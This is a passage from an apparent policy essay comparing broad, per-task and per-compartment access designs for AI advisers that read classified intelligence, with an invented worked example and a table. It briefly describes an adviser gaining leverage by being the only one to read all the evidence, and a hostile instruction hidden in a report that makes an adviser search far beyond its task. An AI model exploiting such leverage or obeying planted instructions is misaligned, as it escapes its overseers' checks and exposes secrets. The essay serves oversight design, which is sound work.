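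In that situation, the AI adviser may be the only one that has read all the evidence. It gains leverage because everyone else sees only part of it, and stricter compartments for the staff would increase that leverage. Senior officials faced the same problem with trusted aides before AI, but an aide could read only so much and had colleagues who knew the subject.

An agency could refuse to let an AI adviser combine a set of compartments unless at least two people belong to all of them and have time to check its work. If fewer than two people qualify, the agency would have to admit more or do without the combined briefing. Admitting two more people to a compartment slightly raises the risk of a human leak, but that risk seems worth accepting if it lets the agency tell when an adviser is wrong.

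Vaintrob worries that if parts of the government adopt AI quickly and the bodies that oversee them do not, the overseers will fall behind even when they are legally entitled to the information. A congressional committee with six cleared staff can't read a million logged sessions, so it will need AI tools of its own.

### One assignment under three designs

An example with invented numbers makes the benefits and drawbacks easier to compare. Suppose an analyst has until Friday to say whether growing fuel deliveries to an Iraqi port are for trade or for war. The analyst is cleared for 12 compartments, each with 40,000 documents. Eight reports matter: five in {IRAQ}, two in {NAVY}, and one in {BANK}, a compartment on foreign payments. The {BANK} report shows that a front company for a foreign navy paid for the fuel, but at the start nobody suspects that {BANK} is relevant.

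*Broad standing access* lets the adviser search everything the analyst may read. It sees the company's name in a port report, searches for the name, and finds all eight reports within an hour.

Under *access per task*, a supervisor first gives the adviser access to 3,000 documents on the port and nearby ships. The adviser finds seven of the reports, notices the company's name, and asks to search for it in {BANK}. The owner of {BANK} approves the request the next day and releases 40 documents, including the one that matters.

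*Separate advisers* serve one compartment each and can't communicate. The analyst questions the {IRAQ} and {NAVY} advisers and combines their answers by hand. The analyst will ask the {BANK} adviser only if the first summary mentions the company, and an adviser that has only port reports might leave it out as an unimportant detail.

| | Broad standing access | Access per task | Separate advisers |
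|---|---|---|---|
| Documents one adviser can reach | 480,000 | 3,040 | 40,000 |
| Pairs of compartments it can combine | 66 | 3 | 0 |
| Important reports found | 8 | 7, or 8 after the request | 7, or 8 if the analyst thinks to ask |
| Time to a first draft | An hour | An hour, plus a day for the request | About a day |
| What an inspector can examine | One log of a very wide search | One log and a named approval for each step | A separate log in each compartment |

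An adviser with broad access gives the best answer on this assignment, but it also has the most leverage on every other assignment. A hostile instruction hidden in one port report could make it search 480,000 documents. Separate advisers can't combine secrets from different compartments, but each can still reach 40,000 documents, far more than the task needs. They also leave the hardest part of the work to the analyst.

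Granting access per task exposes by far the fewest documents and would be the best default for most intelligence work, but it depends on people to approve requests. If 200 analysts' advisers each make three requests a day and each request takes five minutes to judge, that is 50 hours of work a day, or more than six full-time reviewers. If reviewers approved nearly everything, the advisers would still have broad access, but with delays. An agency could let software approve requests within a compartment and have people review only those that cross into another.

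Granting access per task also has the weakness that the 9/11 Commission found in need-to-know, which is that someone has to think of the question. Here the company's name happened to appear in a report that the adviser could read. Otherwise the {BANK} report would have gone unshared, like the NSA's information on Hazmi. A partial remedy is a separate matching program that compares names across compartments and can't read or write anything else. If it found a match, it would notify the owner of the {BANK} compartment, who could decide whether to contact the analyst. If the owner decided against it, the analyst would learn nothing.

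Separate advisers make sense for the few compartments where one leak could get people killed, such as a list of agents' real names. Broad access is easiest to justify when an agency receives warning of an attack and a day's delay could be disastrous. The agency should write rules for that case in advance, naming an official who can open the compartments and ending the access automatically after, say, 48 hours. Otherwise staff will improvise, and the access they grant may outlast the emergency.
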